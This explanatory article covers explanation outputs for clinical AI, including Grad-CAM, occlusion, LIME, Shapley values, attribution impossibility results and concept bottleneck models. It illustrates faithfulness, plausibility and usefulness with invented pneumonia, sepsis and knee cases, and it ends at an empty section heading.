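# Transparency maps and explanation outputs for clinical AI: what they show and what they cannot establish

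## What an explanation output says, and how it differs from a diagnosis

Radiologists increasingly use artificial intelligence when they read mammograms, look for lung nodules or check head scans for bleeding. Many of these systems contain a classifier, a program that sorts an input into categories ("pneumonia", "no pneumonia") and gives each a score. Instead of writing the classifier's rules by hand, developers take a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and train it by changing the numbers until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples. People call the trained network a black box because it gives a score for a new patient without explaining how the score arose.

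To fill that gap, developers often add an explanation output, which is anything the system displays alongside its conclusion to account for it. It may be a coloured overlay on the scan (a heatmap), a list of measurements, a confidence figure, or a paragraph from a language model, a program that generates text. "Transparency map" is a descriptive label, not a standard technical term, for an output that sets out which evidence and uncertainties shaped a conclusion. The literature mostly uses the term explainable AI, or XAI. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues, 2026) uses it to cover both methods that explain a finished black box and models that people can read directly. Regulators use "transparency" more broadly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts apply the word to clear communication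 of a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. A good manual could provide much of this information without explaining any individual patient's result.

### A constructed case

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. A woman of 67 comes to an emergency department with a cough. A chest radiograph tool displays:

- pneumonia, 0.82;
- a heatmap, warmest over the lower right lung;
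- two findings in support: a hazy opacity in that region, and a temperature of 38.6 °C;
- one finding against: the right side of the diaphragm sits high, which suggests that the lung above it has lost volume, as it does in a partial collapse without infection;
- a missing value: C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation;
- a written rationale: "Right lower opacity with fever makes pneumonia the most likely diagnosis."

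A clinician would want more than this display provides, although it looks thorough. It doesn't list alternatives with their scores, show how often a result scored 0.82 is correct, or identify the patients the developers tested the tool on. Every line also appears in the same type, whatever its basis. A fuller version might read as follows.

| Item | In the constructed case | Where it comes from |
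|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Pneumonia, 0.82 | Classifier output |
| Evidence for and against | Opacity and fever for; raised diaphragm against | Thermometer reading; image software for the other two. Effect of each on the score: untested |
| Missing or unusable inputs | No C-reactive protein; film slightly rotated | Automatic check of the inputs |
| Alternatives considered | Partial collapse 0.11; heart failure 0.04 | Classifier output |
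| Uncertainty | Of past films scoring near 0.82, 71% showed pneumonia | Study on films with known diagnoses |
| Scope of validation | Adults, standing, three hospitals; no bedside films | Device documentation |
| Written rationale | "Right lower opacity with fever..." | Language model's statement, untested |

A reader will naturally take 0.82 to mean that 82 in 100 such patients have pneumonia, but in this invented record the true figure is 71.

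Published guidance supports most of these rows. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) advises development teams to document, before any clinical trial, which inputs and which data source most influenced a prediction, calibrated probabilities, a defined fallback for missing data, performance by patient subgroup, and the development data. It also reports from earlier interviews that clinicians regard a certainty score as a kind of explanation, while engineers classify it as reliability information. According to a summary by CITI Program, a research training provider, the recommendations in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) include stating known limitations and noting missing or odd inputs. FDA wrote these recommendations for software that can stay outside device regulation. Durak and colleagues point out that image-analysis software cannot, so for a radiograph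 tool the list is only a guide to what to include.

A tool should also be able to decline to answer. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, says a system should operate only under the conditions for which its makers designed it and only when its confidence is sufficient. In the report's example, a bird classifier receives a photograph of an apple and answers that it found no bird. Similarly, the radiograph tool would withhold the 0.82 for a bedside film, since nobody had validated the tool on such films.

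The reader also has to judge each row differently. *Framework for Classifying Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Algorithms in Clinical Medicine* (Gniadek, Kang and colleagues, 2023) divides explanations into statistical confidence, resemblance to earlier groups of patients, and association with a known disease mechanism. The 71% is a statistical confidence, which the clinician has to weigh against the risks of treating and of waiting. If the tool had reported a resemblance to earlier patients, the clinician would have to judge whether this woman belongs in that group. "Opacity with fever" points to a disease mechanism, which the clinician can check against what she knows about infection.

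### A claim about the patient and a claim about the system

A diagnosis such as "this woman has pneumonia" is a claim about a patient, and its truth doesn't depend on any software. A sputum culture, a CT scan or her response to antibiotics can provide evidence for or against it. Gniadek and colleagues stress that validation in medicine means validation against patient outcomes, and that agreement with a reference method is not enough. An explanation output such as "the opacity raised the score" is a claim about a program, and it could be true even if the woman turned out to be healthy. Checking it requires examining the program, for instance by blanking out the opacity and computing the score again, rather than running a blood test on the patient.

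The two claims are easy to confuse because the same words can express both. Suppose an engineer inspects the software and finds that the classifier receives only the film, while the language model receives the score, the image findings and the patient's record. Then the fever contributed nothing to the score of 0.82, and having the missing C-reactive protein result would not have changed it. "Opacity with fever makes pneumonia likely" is still sound medicine, but it is false as an account of how the classifier produced the score.

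The rationale lacks a property that researchers call faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language software whose terms have spread to medicine, describes it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The fever also illustrates a warning from the computer scientist Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes. Giving correct arguments for the task is a separate property that does not depend on how the model decided.

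This ambiguity is harder to see in a heatmap. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a single pixel has no meaning of its own. When an overlay covers a kidney, the viewer recognises the kidney, but nobody knows whether the model used its shape or something else in the same patch. They think health records are easier to interpret because "glucose" means the same to the clinician as it does in the data. Even with health records, though, the explanation describes the model. They say such techniques generally don't provide evidence of causal effects, so if a tool gave great weight to a high C-reactive protein, it would not follow that lowering the protein would help the patient.

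*Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as E = g(e, x, ŷ, M), where M is the model, x the input, ŷ the prediction, and e the "evidence", meaning objective numbers from the model such as its internal weights. The function g is the interpretation, the meaning that people attach to those numbers. For the radiograph, e is a grid of values and g is the sentence "warm colours mark what mattered". This interpretation can be wrong even if the numbers are exactly right. In practice, researchers propose an interpretation as a hypothesis, and Rizzo and colleagues note that people tend to form it the way they explain one another's behaviour, which favours stories that sound natural.

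### Right or wrong, faithful or unfaithful

Phillips and colleagues write that "explanation accuracy is a distinct concept from decision accuracy." An explanation can be accurate or inaccurate whether the decision is right or wrong, which gives four combinations.

Suppose the conclusion is right and the explanation is faithful: the culture confirms pneumonia, and blanking the warm region of the heatmap makes the score collapse. The clinician may infer that the score depended on that patch of lung on this film, but not that the tool will do the same on another scanner. A faithful heatmap could also show that the tool relied on something other than the disease. It could light up the corner of the film, where a marker shows that staff used a portable machine at the bedside. Durak and colleagues cite pneumonia models that relied on portable imaging and on features peculiar to a hospital's equipment,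 and models for pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. If the corner lights up, the clinician should treat the correct answer as poor evidence that the tool will be right about the next patient.

**Right conclusion, unfaithful explanation.** The score came from the bedside marker, the heatmap covers the opacity, and the woman does have pneumonia. Everything on the screen agrees with what the clinician sees, and treatment works. None of this justifies a conclusion about how the tool works, but the clinician will probably come away believing that it responds to opacities. The harm falls on a later patient whose film has no marker and whose pneumonia scores low. Durak and colleagues find a plausible but unfaithful explanation more worrying than a faithful but implausible one, because nobody can tell it from a faithful explanation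 by looking at it.

**The conclusion is wrong, but the explanation is faithful.** The patient has a partially collapsed lung without infection, and the opacity did drive the score. The explanation is useful here because the clinician can see this, weigh the raised diaphragm against the opacity, and discount the score of 0.82. It also helps developers investigate the error. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanation methods to handle wrong predictions just as well as right ones, so they reject tests of faithfulness that compare an explanation with the answer a human would have given.

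**The conclusion can be wrong and the explanation unfaithful.** Suppose the marker drove the score, the woman has no infection, and the tool's explanation is a persuasive paragraph about a harmless shadow. A clinician who accepts all this wrongly believes that the woman has an infection and that the shadow drove the score. If the clinician rejects the result on other evidence, she still does not know why the tool failed, and her report to the vendor will send the engineers to the wrong part of the film.

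At the bedside, a clinician cannot tell which of the four cases she is in. Follow-up usually shows whether the conclusion was right, but checking the explanation requires testing the system, and most clinicians have neither the access nor the time. Cinà and colleagues are more hopeful about individual cases. They argue that physicians already weigh conflicting results, such as a mass on CT that looks infectious in a patient whose infection markers are normal, and can weigh an explanation alongside them. If it shows that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, the clinician has a reason to distrust the prediction. The argument is sound, provided that the displayed weights are the ones the model used. Without that assumption, she can still safely treat each listed finding as something to look for in the patient.

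### Plausible, faithful, useful

People may call an explanation "good" because it is faithful, plausible or useful, and they confuse these properties. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a person who knows the subject. Jacovi and Goldberg, in their follow-up paper *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), add that plausibility doesn't depend on whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. An explanation is useful if people who see it make better decisions than people who see only the conclusion. Other authors write "persuasiveness" for plausibility or "fidelity" for faithfulness.

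Any one of the three can occur alone. If the radiograph tool's heatmap simply coloured the haziest part of every film, without using the classifier, radiologists would find it plausible. But it would report nothing about the score, and it would improve no decision if they had already spotted the haze. A complete printout of the network's millions of internal numbers would be as faithful as possible, but nobody could find it convincing or act on it. Phillips and colleagues describe a milder version of this tension, in which detail makes an explanation more accurate but less accessible.

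An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how a system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary program that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users do better at their task because they trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, even though the highlights don't reflect how the program decided. A useful explanation need not be plausible either. Suppose the radiograph tool's overlay were meaningless speckle that happened to be denser when the score was wrong. Clinicians who learned from experience to doubt scores with dense speckle would make better decisions.

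Evidence for one property of an explanation, whether plausibility, faithfulness or usefulness, does not establish the others. Radiologists' approval of a heatmap is a measure of its plausibility, while a trial in which doctors improve measures usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, arguing that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. A laboratory test of faithfulness cannot show that doctors will benefit, and Bakumenko and colleagues accept that only studies with users can establish that. Gniadek and colleagues raise the possibility that an algorithm with weaker predictions might produce better outcomes if its explanations lead clinicians to act better.

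Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input where the two differ, and Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. A heatmap might be reliable for large opacities and poor for small nodules. Rizzo and colleagues sketch a score for this, Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ, summed over the model's processing steps. The term εᵢ is how far the evidence reaches into step i, and φᵢ is how accurately the interpretation describes that step. Evidence from one small part of a large network keeps the total low even if it is interpreted accurately. Nobody can yet assign φᵢ a value with confidence. Rizzo and colleagues say that formal proofs of faithfulness are still missing and that researchers rely on indirect tests.

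### Explanations beside the decision, and steps within it

The heatmap and the paragraph in the constructed case are post hoc explanations. Separate software produces them after or alongside the decision. The decision does not depend on them, so deleting both would leave the score at 0.82.

By contrast, another tool, also invented, works by points. It grades the opacity from 0 to 3, adds 1 for fever, subtracts 1 for a raised diaphragm, and reports pneumonia at 3 or more. The woman gets 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. If a radiologist thinks the opacity deserves only a 2 and changes the grade, the total drops to 2 and the tool no longer reports pneumonia, because it calculates its result from the steps it displays. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable and give decision trees and regression formulas as the common examples.

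Several writers want medicine to prefer readable models. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), by Babic and colleagues, cautions against requiring explanations of black-box systems, because at present such a rule means relying on post hoc explanations. Health Exec, a trade publication, quotes their claim that these give users an "ersatz understanding", meaning that users believe they understand the black box better but do not. Durak and colleagues see a strong argument for using a readable model wherever one performs comparably, but still consider post hoc methods crucial for auditing the black boxes that hospitals already run.

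The label "interpretable" also needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg treat it as a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention weights, the numbers inside a network that set how much each part of the input counts in a given step. Researchers had taken these as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that reading. Rizzo and colleagues reject the sharp division and place models on a continuum from easy to hard to explain. The points tool shows why a continuum may fit better. Anyone can check its sum, but if a neural network supplies the opacity grade, most of the total comes from a black box.

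## What heatmaps and feature scores calculate

Heatmaps and lists of contributing measurements both come from attribution, a calculation that divides credit for a model's output among its inputs, such as the pixels of a scan or the values in a patient's record. Several attribution methods are in common use, and each involves choices that change the numbers a clinician sees.

### Grad-CAM and occlusion

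Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the image in layer after layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that turns these grids into a heatmap for one class at a time. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, the method draws one map for "cat" and another for "dog". Given a chest film, it can draw a map for "pneumonia".

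1. Take the network's raw score for pneumonia, y, before the network converts it into a probability. For every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer, compute the gradient, which is how fast y would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ. Here Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, i and j give the row and column, and Z is the number of cells.
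3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results, and replace negative totals with zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.
4. Enlarge the grid L to the size of the film, fill in the values between cells, and colour it.

Suppose the last layer had only two feature maps of four cells each. A filter for haze gives 0 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 4 in the bottom row, and its weight is 0.5. A filter for sharp rib edges gives 2 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row, and its weight is −0.5. The weighted sum is −1 and −0.5 in the top row and 0.5 and 1.5 in the bottom row. Setting the negative values to zero leaves colour only in the bottom row, where the right-hand cell is warmest.

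The heatmap is coarse because it is computed on a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. On a film 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide, so the map could not outline a small nodule. The smooth shading between cells is interpolation. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer as a compromise, because deeper layers capture more meaningful patterns but the layers after it discard information about position.

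Producing the map discards some information. Step 3 would leave the raised diaphragm in the constructed pneumonia case uncoloured because it counted against the diagnosis. A filter that raises the score in one part of the film and lowers it in another can get a weight near zero in step 2, because the two effects are averaged. Software also commonly rescales each map so that its largest value gets the hottest colour, so a film that scored 0.05 can look as red as one that scored 0.95.

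Occlusion changes the input instead. Zeiler and Fergus covered one patch of an image, ran the classifier again, recorded how far the score fell, and moved on to the next patch. Each number is a measured change in output, although it depends on the size of the patch and what covers it. Covering 196 positions on a film takes 196 extra runs, while Grad-CAM needs one run forward and part of one backward. Selvaraju and colleagues found the occlusion and Grad-CAM maps very similar on their picture of a cat and a dog. LIME, another common method, hides many random combinations of regions, fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, and uses the weights as the map.

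### Dividing a prediction with Shapley values

A model's output often depends on combinations of measurements, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. Suppose an invented model estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its estimate is 10% at baseline, 30% with only the patient's high lactate (a blood chemical that often rises in severe illness), 20% with only her fast heart rate, and 60% with both. Lactate appears to add 20 percentage points if it is added before heart rate and 40 if it is added after it.

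The Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of dividing a team's earnings among its members, averages over all the orders.

| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then heart rate | 20 (10% to 30%) | 30 (30% to 60%) |
| Heart rate, then lactate | 40 (20% to 60%) | 10 (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Lactate receives 30 points and heart rate 20, which add up to the 50-point rise. Alone, lactate would add 20 points and heart rate 10. The remaining 20 points appear only when both findings are present, and the method splits them equally by convention, not because of anything about sepsis.

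For n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where S runs over every set of the other inputs and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only those in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Twenty inputs already give more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP method on this formula, along with faster ways to approximate it.

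Lundberg and Lee also argue for preferring Shapley values because, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions together. The scores and the baseline add up to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this result. But the scores are unique only for a given choice of v(S). Most models cannot run with a blank input, so the software has to substitute something for a missing heart rate, for example.

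### The scores depend on the reference

The substitute value usually comes from a reference patient or group, also called the baseline. The 10% above was the model's output for a reference patient with normal lactate and a normal heart rate. The hospital could instead compare the woman with a patient who has normal lactate but the same heart rate as hers. The model's output for that patient is 20%. Because the two heart rates are the same, heart rate scores zero, and the whole difference between the two patients' outputs is attributed to lactate.

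| Reference patient | Output for reference | Lactate | Heart rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lactate, normal heart rate | 10% | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Normal lactate, fast heart rate | 20% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| High lactate, normal heart rate | 30% | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The patient, the model and the 60% are the same in every row, and every row is correct, yet the leading contributor changes. Many tools average over a group of reference patients, but the choice of group affects the scores in the same way. If half the group resembled the reference patient in the top row and the other half resembled the one in the middle row, lactate would score 35 and heart rate 10.

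Each score is therefore a share of the difference between this prediction and the reference output. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* applies Shapley values to predictions of complications in surgery. It scores a whole signal, such as a heart-rate trace, by adding up the scores of the signal's features, because if it averaged them, the scores would no longer sum to that difference. The shares may be in units other than percentage points, such as log-odds, so a clinician needs to know the unit as well as the reference.

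Like other explanation outputs, the scores describe the model, not the patient. They would add up to the same total even if the woman did not have sepsis. A drug that slowed her heart to a normal rate would lower the model's output from 60% to 30% without treating any infection.

An input can receive a nonzero score even when it has no association with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease linked to blood pressure but not to age. With invented numbers, suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half the person's age, and the disease adds 20. A reading of 140 then indicates disease at age 40 but health at age 80. A good model has to subtract the effect of age, so age receives a nonzero score although the disease is equally common at every age. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues list gradients,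 LIME, SHAP and several other methods that give suppressors nonzero scores, though for Shapley values this can depend on how v(S) is defined.

The blood-pressure model does depend on age, so the scores describe the model accurately when they credit age. Haufe and colleagues therefore warn that an expert who rejects a model for giving weight to something medically irrelevant may be rejecting a sensible correction. In an image, the lighting could play the same role as age.

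### Correlated and overdetermined inputs

Medical measurements often carry overlapping information. Suppose another sepsis tool receives two lactate readings, one arterial and one venous, which always match in practice. Its formula uses only the arterial reading and gives 10% at baseline and 50% when lactate is high. If the software substitutes values one input at a time, the arterial reading scores 40 and the venous reading scores 0. The software could instead define v(S) as the expected output given the known inputs. Knowing either reading reveals the other, so either one alone gives an expected output of 50%, and each scores 20.

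Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the model's expected output given the known inputs, then offer the one-at-a-time substitution as a simplification that assumes independent inputs. Substituting one value at a time runs the model on patients who don't exist, with high arterial and normal venous lactate. The original definition avoids this but gives half the credit to a reading that the formula doesn't use.

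Correlation also makes scores unstable when developers retrain a model. Training could just as easily have produced a tool that used only the venous reading. That tool would make the same predictions for every real patient, but the two scores would swap under one-at-a-time substitution. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a short proof that if equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no single ranking that places every input can match them all. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, so the 68% figure needs confirmation. The proof also applies only to rankings meant to hold across retrained models, not to explanations of the one model a hospital has installed.

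Attribution maps for heart tracings are similarly unstable. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of electrocardiogram classifiers, compared maps from models that differed only in the random seed, the starting point for training. The models all performed well, but their maps correlated at only 0.52 on average. The figure was 0.57 even for normal rhythm, where few segments of the tracing should matter. The study also notes that highlighting a T-wave, the bump after each heartbeat's main spike, doesn't show whether its height, shape or timing mattered.

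Overdetermined cases pose a different difficulty. Several pieces of evidence are each enough for the conclusion, so removing any one changes nothing. The table compares three invented models for a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure. All three output 10% when neither finding is present.

| Model | One finding alone | Both | Fall when one is removed | Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
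| Either finding suffices | 60% | 60% | 0 | 25 and 25 |
| Each adds a fixed amount | 35% | 60% | 25 | 25 and 25 |
| Both are necessary | 10% | 60% | 50 | 25 and 25 |

When either finding alone is enough to produce the high risk estimate, removing them one at a time suggests that neither matters, even though removing both would lower the estimate to 10%. Shapley scores avoid this mistake, but they are identical for all three models, even though removing the blood pressure reading would leave the predicted risk at 60%, 35% or 10%, depending on the model. A clinician who suspects that the reading is faulty would want to know which model she has.

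### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The example was built so that the three models share their scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such coincidences are unavoidable for a large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the reference. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, have both properties. Caraker and colleagues misreport the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, because its values don't add up to the output difference.

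Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who uses an input's score to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near a given patient, such as whether its output rises or falls when lactate increases slightly. They measure the user's sensitivity and specificity, as for a diagnostic test, and take the worst result over all the models that fit each account. They prove that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, so in this worst case the user does no better than a coin toss.

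A model with a single input shows why. Suppose it outputs 60% at the patient's lactate of 4 and 10% at the reference value of 1. Completeness fixes the score at the difference, 50 percentage points. But the output of a flexible model with those two values could be either rising or falling at 4. The general proof likewise leaves the model's behaviour near the patient unchanged and alters it elsewhere until the score takes any desired value.

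The proof assumes that the input can vary around the patient's value and that part of the reference lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave as required near the patient's value and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst networks a mathematician can construct, and they accept that the networks training produces might avoid the problem. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they show that the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether scores showed which way to move an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed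 close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but on images every method was near chance. These results support the theorem beyond its worst case, though none of the datasets came from patient care, and the image tests scored single pixels, while a radiologist looks at regions.

Some questions about a model's behaviour can still be answered. If the model is linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient reliably shows how the output responds to very small changes in an input. To test larger changes, an engineer can run the model many times with altered inputs and observe the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten inputs, and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% response to a 5% change with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.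 The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the engineer has to choose a specific question.

The theorem also matters for a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that a rule had no effect on the survival comparison. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the values alone cannot support this conclusion, though they do not show that it was false. A feature can score zero while the output still depends on it, as heart rate did in the sepsis example.

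### Why reasonable methods disagree

Grad-CAM measures gradients in a late layer of the network, occlusion measures how much the model's score drops when one patch of the image is hidden, LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on many partly hidden images, and SHAP averages contributions relative to a reference. Because these are different quantities, two correct calculations for the same film and model can highlight different regions.

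Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, measured how far these maps differ in practice. The study trained three networks to recognise breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using small square images cut from microscope slides. It then produced five kinds of map: Grad-CAM, a refinement called Grad-CAM++ that weights each grid cell separately, two versions of LIME, and SHAP. It applied a threshold to turn each map into a marked region and measured the overlap between regions with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The coefficient ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions.

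Average overlap was lowest between Grad-CAM and the LIME version that uses a square grid (0.52), and highest between Grad-CAM++ and the other LIME version (0.71). Grad-CAM and its refinement, Grad-CAM++, reached only 0.62. No method was best on every measure. Grad-CAM++ came closest to pathologists' markings, and SHAP did best in tests that altered the pixels each method ranked highest. Speed varied most, from 0.04 seconds per image for Grad-CAM to 31.7 seconds for the slower LIME version, which would take at least 87 hours of processor time for one slide.

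In some of the slides, tumour filled the whole image. LIME gave low weights everywhere in these images, while Grad-CAM++ and SHAP still gave higher ones. Hiding part of the tumour leaves plenty of it visible, so a method that works by hiding regions gives each region little weight.

Costa da Silva takes overlaps above 0.65 among Grad-CAM++, SHAP and the slower LIME version as evidence that the shared regions drove the decision, and suggests showing pathologists the areas where at least two of these methods agree. The scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because two regions placed at random, each covering half of an image, would have an expected Dice score of 0.5. The meaning of 0.52 or even 0.71 therefore depends on how large the marked regions were. The study also has a single author and one dataset. One of its main figures, a correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy and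 its maps' agreement with pathologists, doesn't match the published averages, which give about 0.50.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* treats small differences between two maps as normal and large ones as a warning, as when one map marks a lung mass and the other marks the edge of the film. It advises a clinician facing conflicting maps to look for validation data, report the conflict to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and reach her own judgement without deferring to either map. It also warns against choosing the map that fits her first impression, since that would only confirm it.

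## Systems that decide through steps a clinician can inspect

The invented points tool for pneumonia calculated its result from the steps it displayed. Developers can build real imaging systems the same way by splitting them into two parts. The first turns the scan into something a clinician can read, such as a map of tissues or a list of findings. The second computes the conclusion from that map or list alone, so any error a clinician finds there is a fault in how the system reached its decision.

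### A tissue map between scan and referral

The AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London developed an influential medical version. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which analyses optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans. These scans use reflected near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional picture of the retina. The system recommends whether the hospital should see a patient urgently, semi-urgently, routinely, or for observation only.

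A segmentation network labels each point of the scan as one of 15 classes, which cover normal anatomy, signs of disease and image artefacts. It was trained on 877 scans, with tissues outlined by hand in only about 3 of each scan's 128 slices. A separate classifier takes only the tissue map as input, estimates the probability of several diseases and recommends a referral. It was trained on maps of 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, each labelled with a known diagnosis and the best referral decision.

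De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 other patients, using later medical records to establish the right referral. The system was wrong for 5.5% of them. Of eight experts who read the same scans, the two best were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, and the other six did significantly worse than the system. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the clinical notes, five of the eight came close to the system's performance. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed urgent care. The study used existing scans, so it could not show whether patients would keep more of their sight if clinicians used the system.

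The team also trained a network to go straight from scan to referral, to test whether the readable step reduced accuracy. Both systems had an error rate of 5.5%.

Some parts of a scan are too blurred for anyone to name the tissue with confidence. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained five copies of the segmentation network, and each produces its own map. The maps agree where the structures are clear but can differ where they are blurred. A viewer plays the maps as a video, which shows where they differ. Five classifiers then process the maps, and the system combines their results. The maps can agree and still be wrong, because all five networks learned from the same hand-drawn outlines and could share a mistake.

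The maps also exposed a failure on scans from another manufacturer's machine, where the error rate rose to 46.6% among 116 patients. The segmentation network labelled unfamiliar structures as extra layers of retina, and its five maps differed strongly from one another, so anyone looking at them could have seen that something was wrong before reading the referral. The team added 152 hand-labelled scans from the new machine and retrained only the segmentation network, which reduced the error rate to 3.4%.

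Much of the decision remains hidden because the classifier is itself a deep neural network. Suppose a map shows fluid beneath the retina and a detached layer, and the classifier recommends urgent referral. The clinician can check both findings against the scan, but the map doesn't show whether the fluid, the detachment or the combination led to the recommendation. To investigate, an engineer could erase the fluid from the map and run the classifier again, or apply an attribution method to the map, but attribution methods would have the same difficulties here as on ordinary images. The map also omits anything that its 15 labels don't cover. De Fauw and colleagues suggest adding channels for features such as inflammation if other diseases require them.

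### Named findings as the intermediate step

A concept bottleneck model replaces the tissue map with a short list of named findings, called concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this design on knee radiographs in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their model scores ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and computes the severity of arthritis from those scores.

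An invented example with three findings, each graded from 0 to 3, shows how a correction works. The model multiplies each grade by a fixed weight, adds the results and rounds the total to a severity grade.

| Finding | Weight | Model's reading | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint space | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Bone spurs | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hardened bone | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 1.6, severity 2 | 0.7, severity 1 |

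The radiologist sees that the supposed bone spurs are an artefact of the film and changes that grade to 0. The total falls from 1.6 to 0.7, and the model's output changes to mild disease. She now also knows that the model's original answer depended on the spur grade.

Koh and colleagues measured how much such corrections reduce the model's error. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, correcting just two findings reduced the typical error (root mean square) from a little over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, however. The researchers simulated the corrections by copying in the grades on file, so the result assumes a clinician who always knows the true finding and always enters it.

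*Building Trustworthy Clinical AI*, a 2025 blog post about a commentary in *Nature*, describes a clinician correcting a tumour's grade in the same way and suggests that this lets the AI learn with the team. In the design Koh and colleagues tested, a correction changes the prediction for one patient but not the trained model.

Developers could instead train an ordinary network and look for the findings inside it afterwards. Koh and colleagues tried this with a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a finding from the network's internal numbers. The probe's estimates had a typical error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe would not show that the network used the finding to reach its answer.

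*Knee-xRAI* (2026) also uses this design for knees, grading arthritis from separately scored findings. When the final stage no longer received the joint-space measurements, the share of the most severe cases it recognised fell from 88% to 0%, and the share for the next grade down fell from 76% to 19%. The prediction therefore depends on joint space, as it should, because the grading scale defines severe disease largely by the loss of that space.

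The system was much worse at grading bone spurs. Its average agreement with the human labels was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and at one of the four sites it was 0.10. The spur grade shown to a clinician would often be wrong, even when the overall severity is right. Showing the grade helps only if she checks it against the film, and with agreement this low she would have to check every film herself.

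### Stored examples and maps that add up

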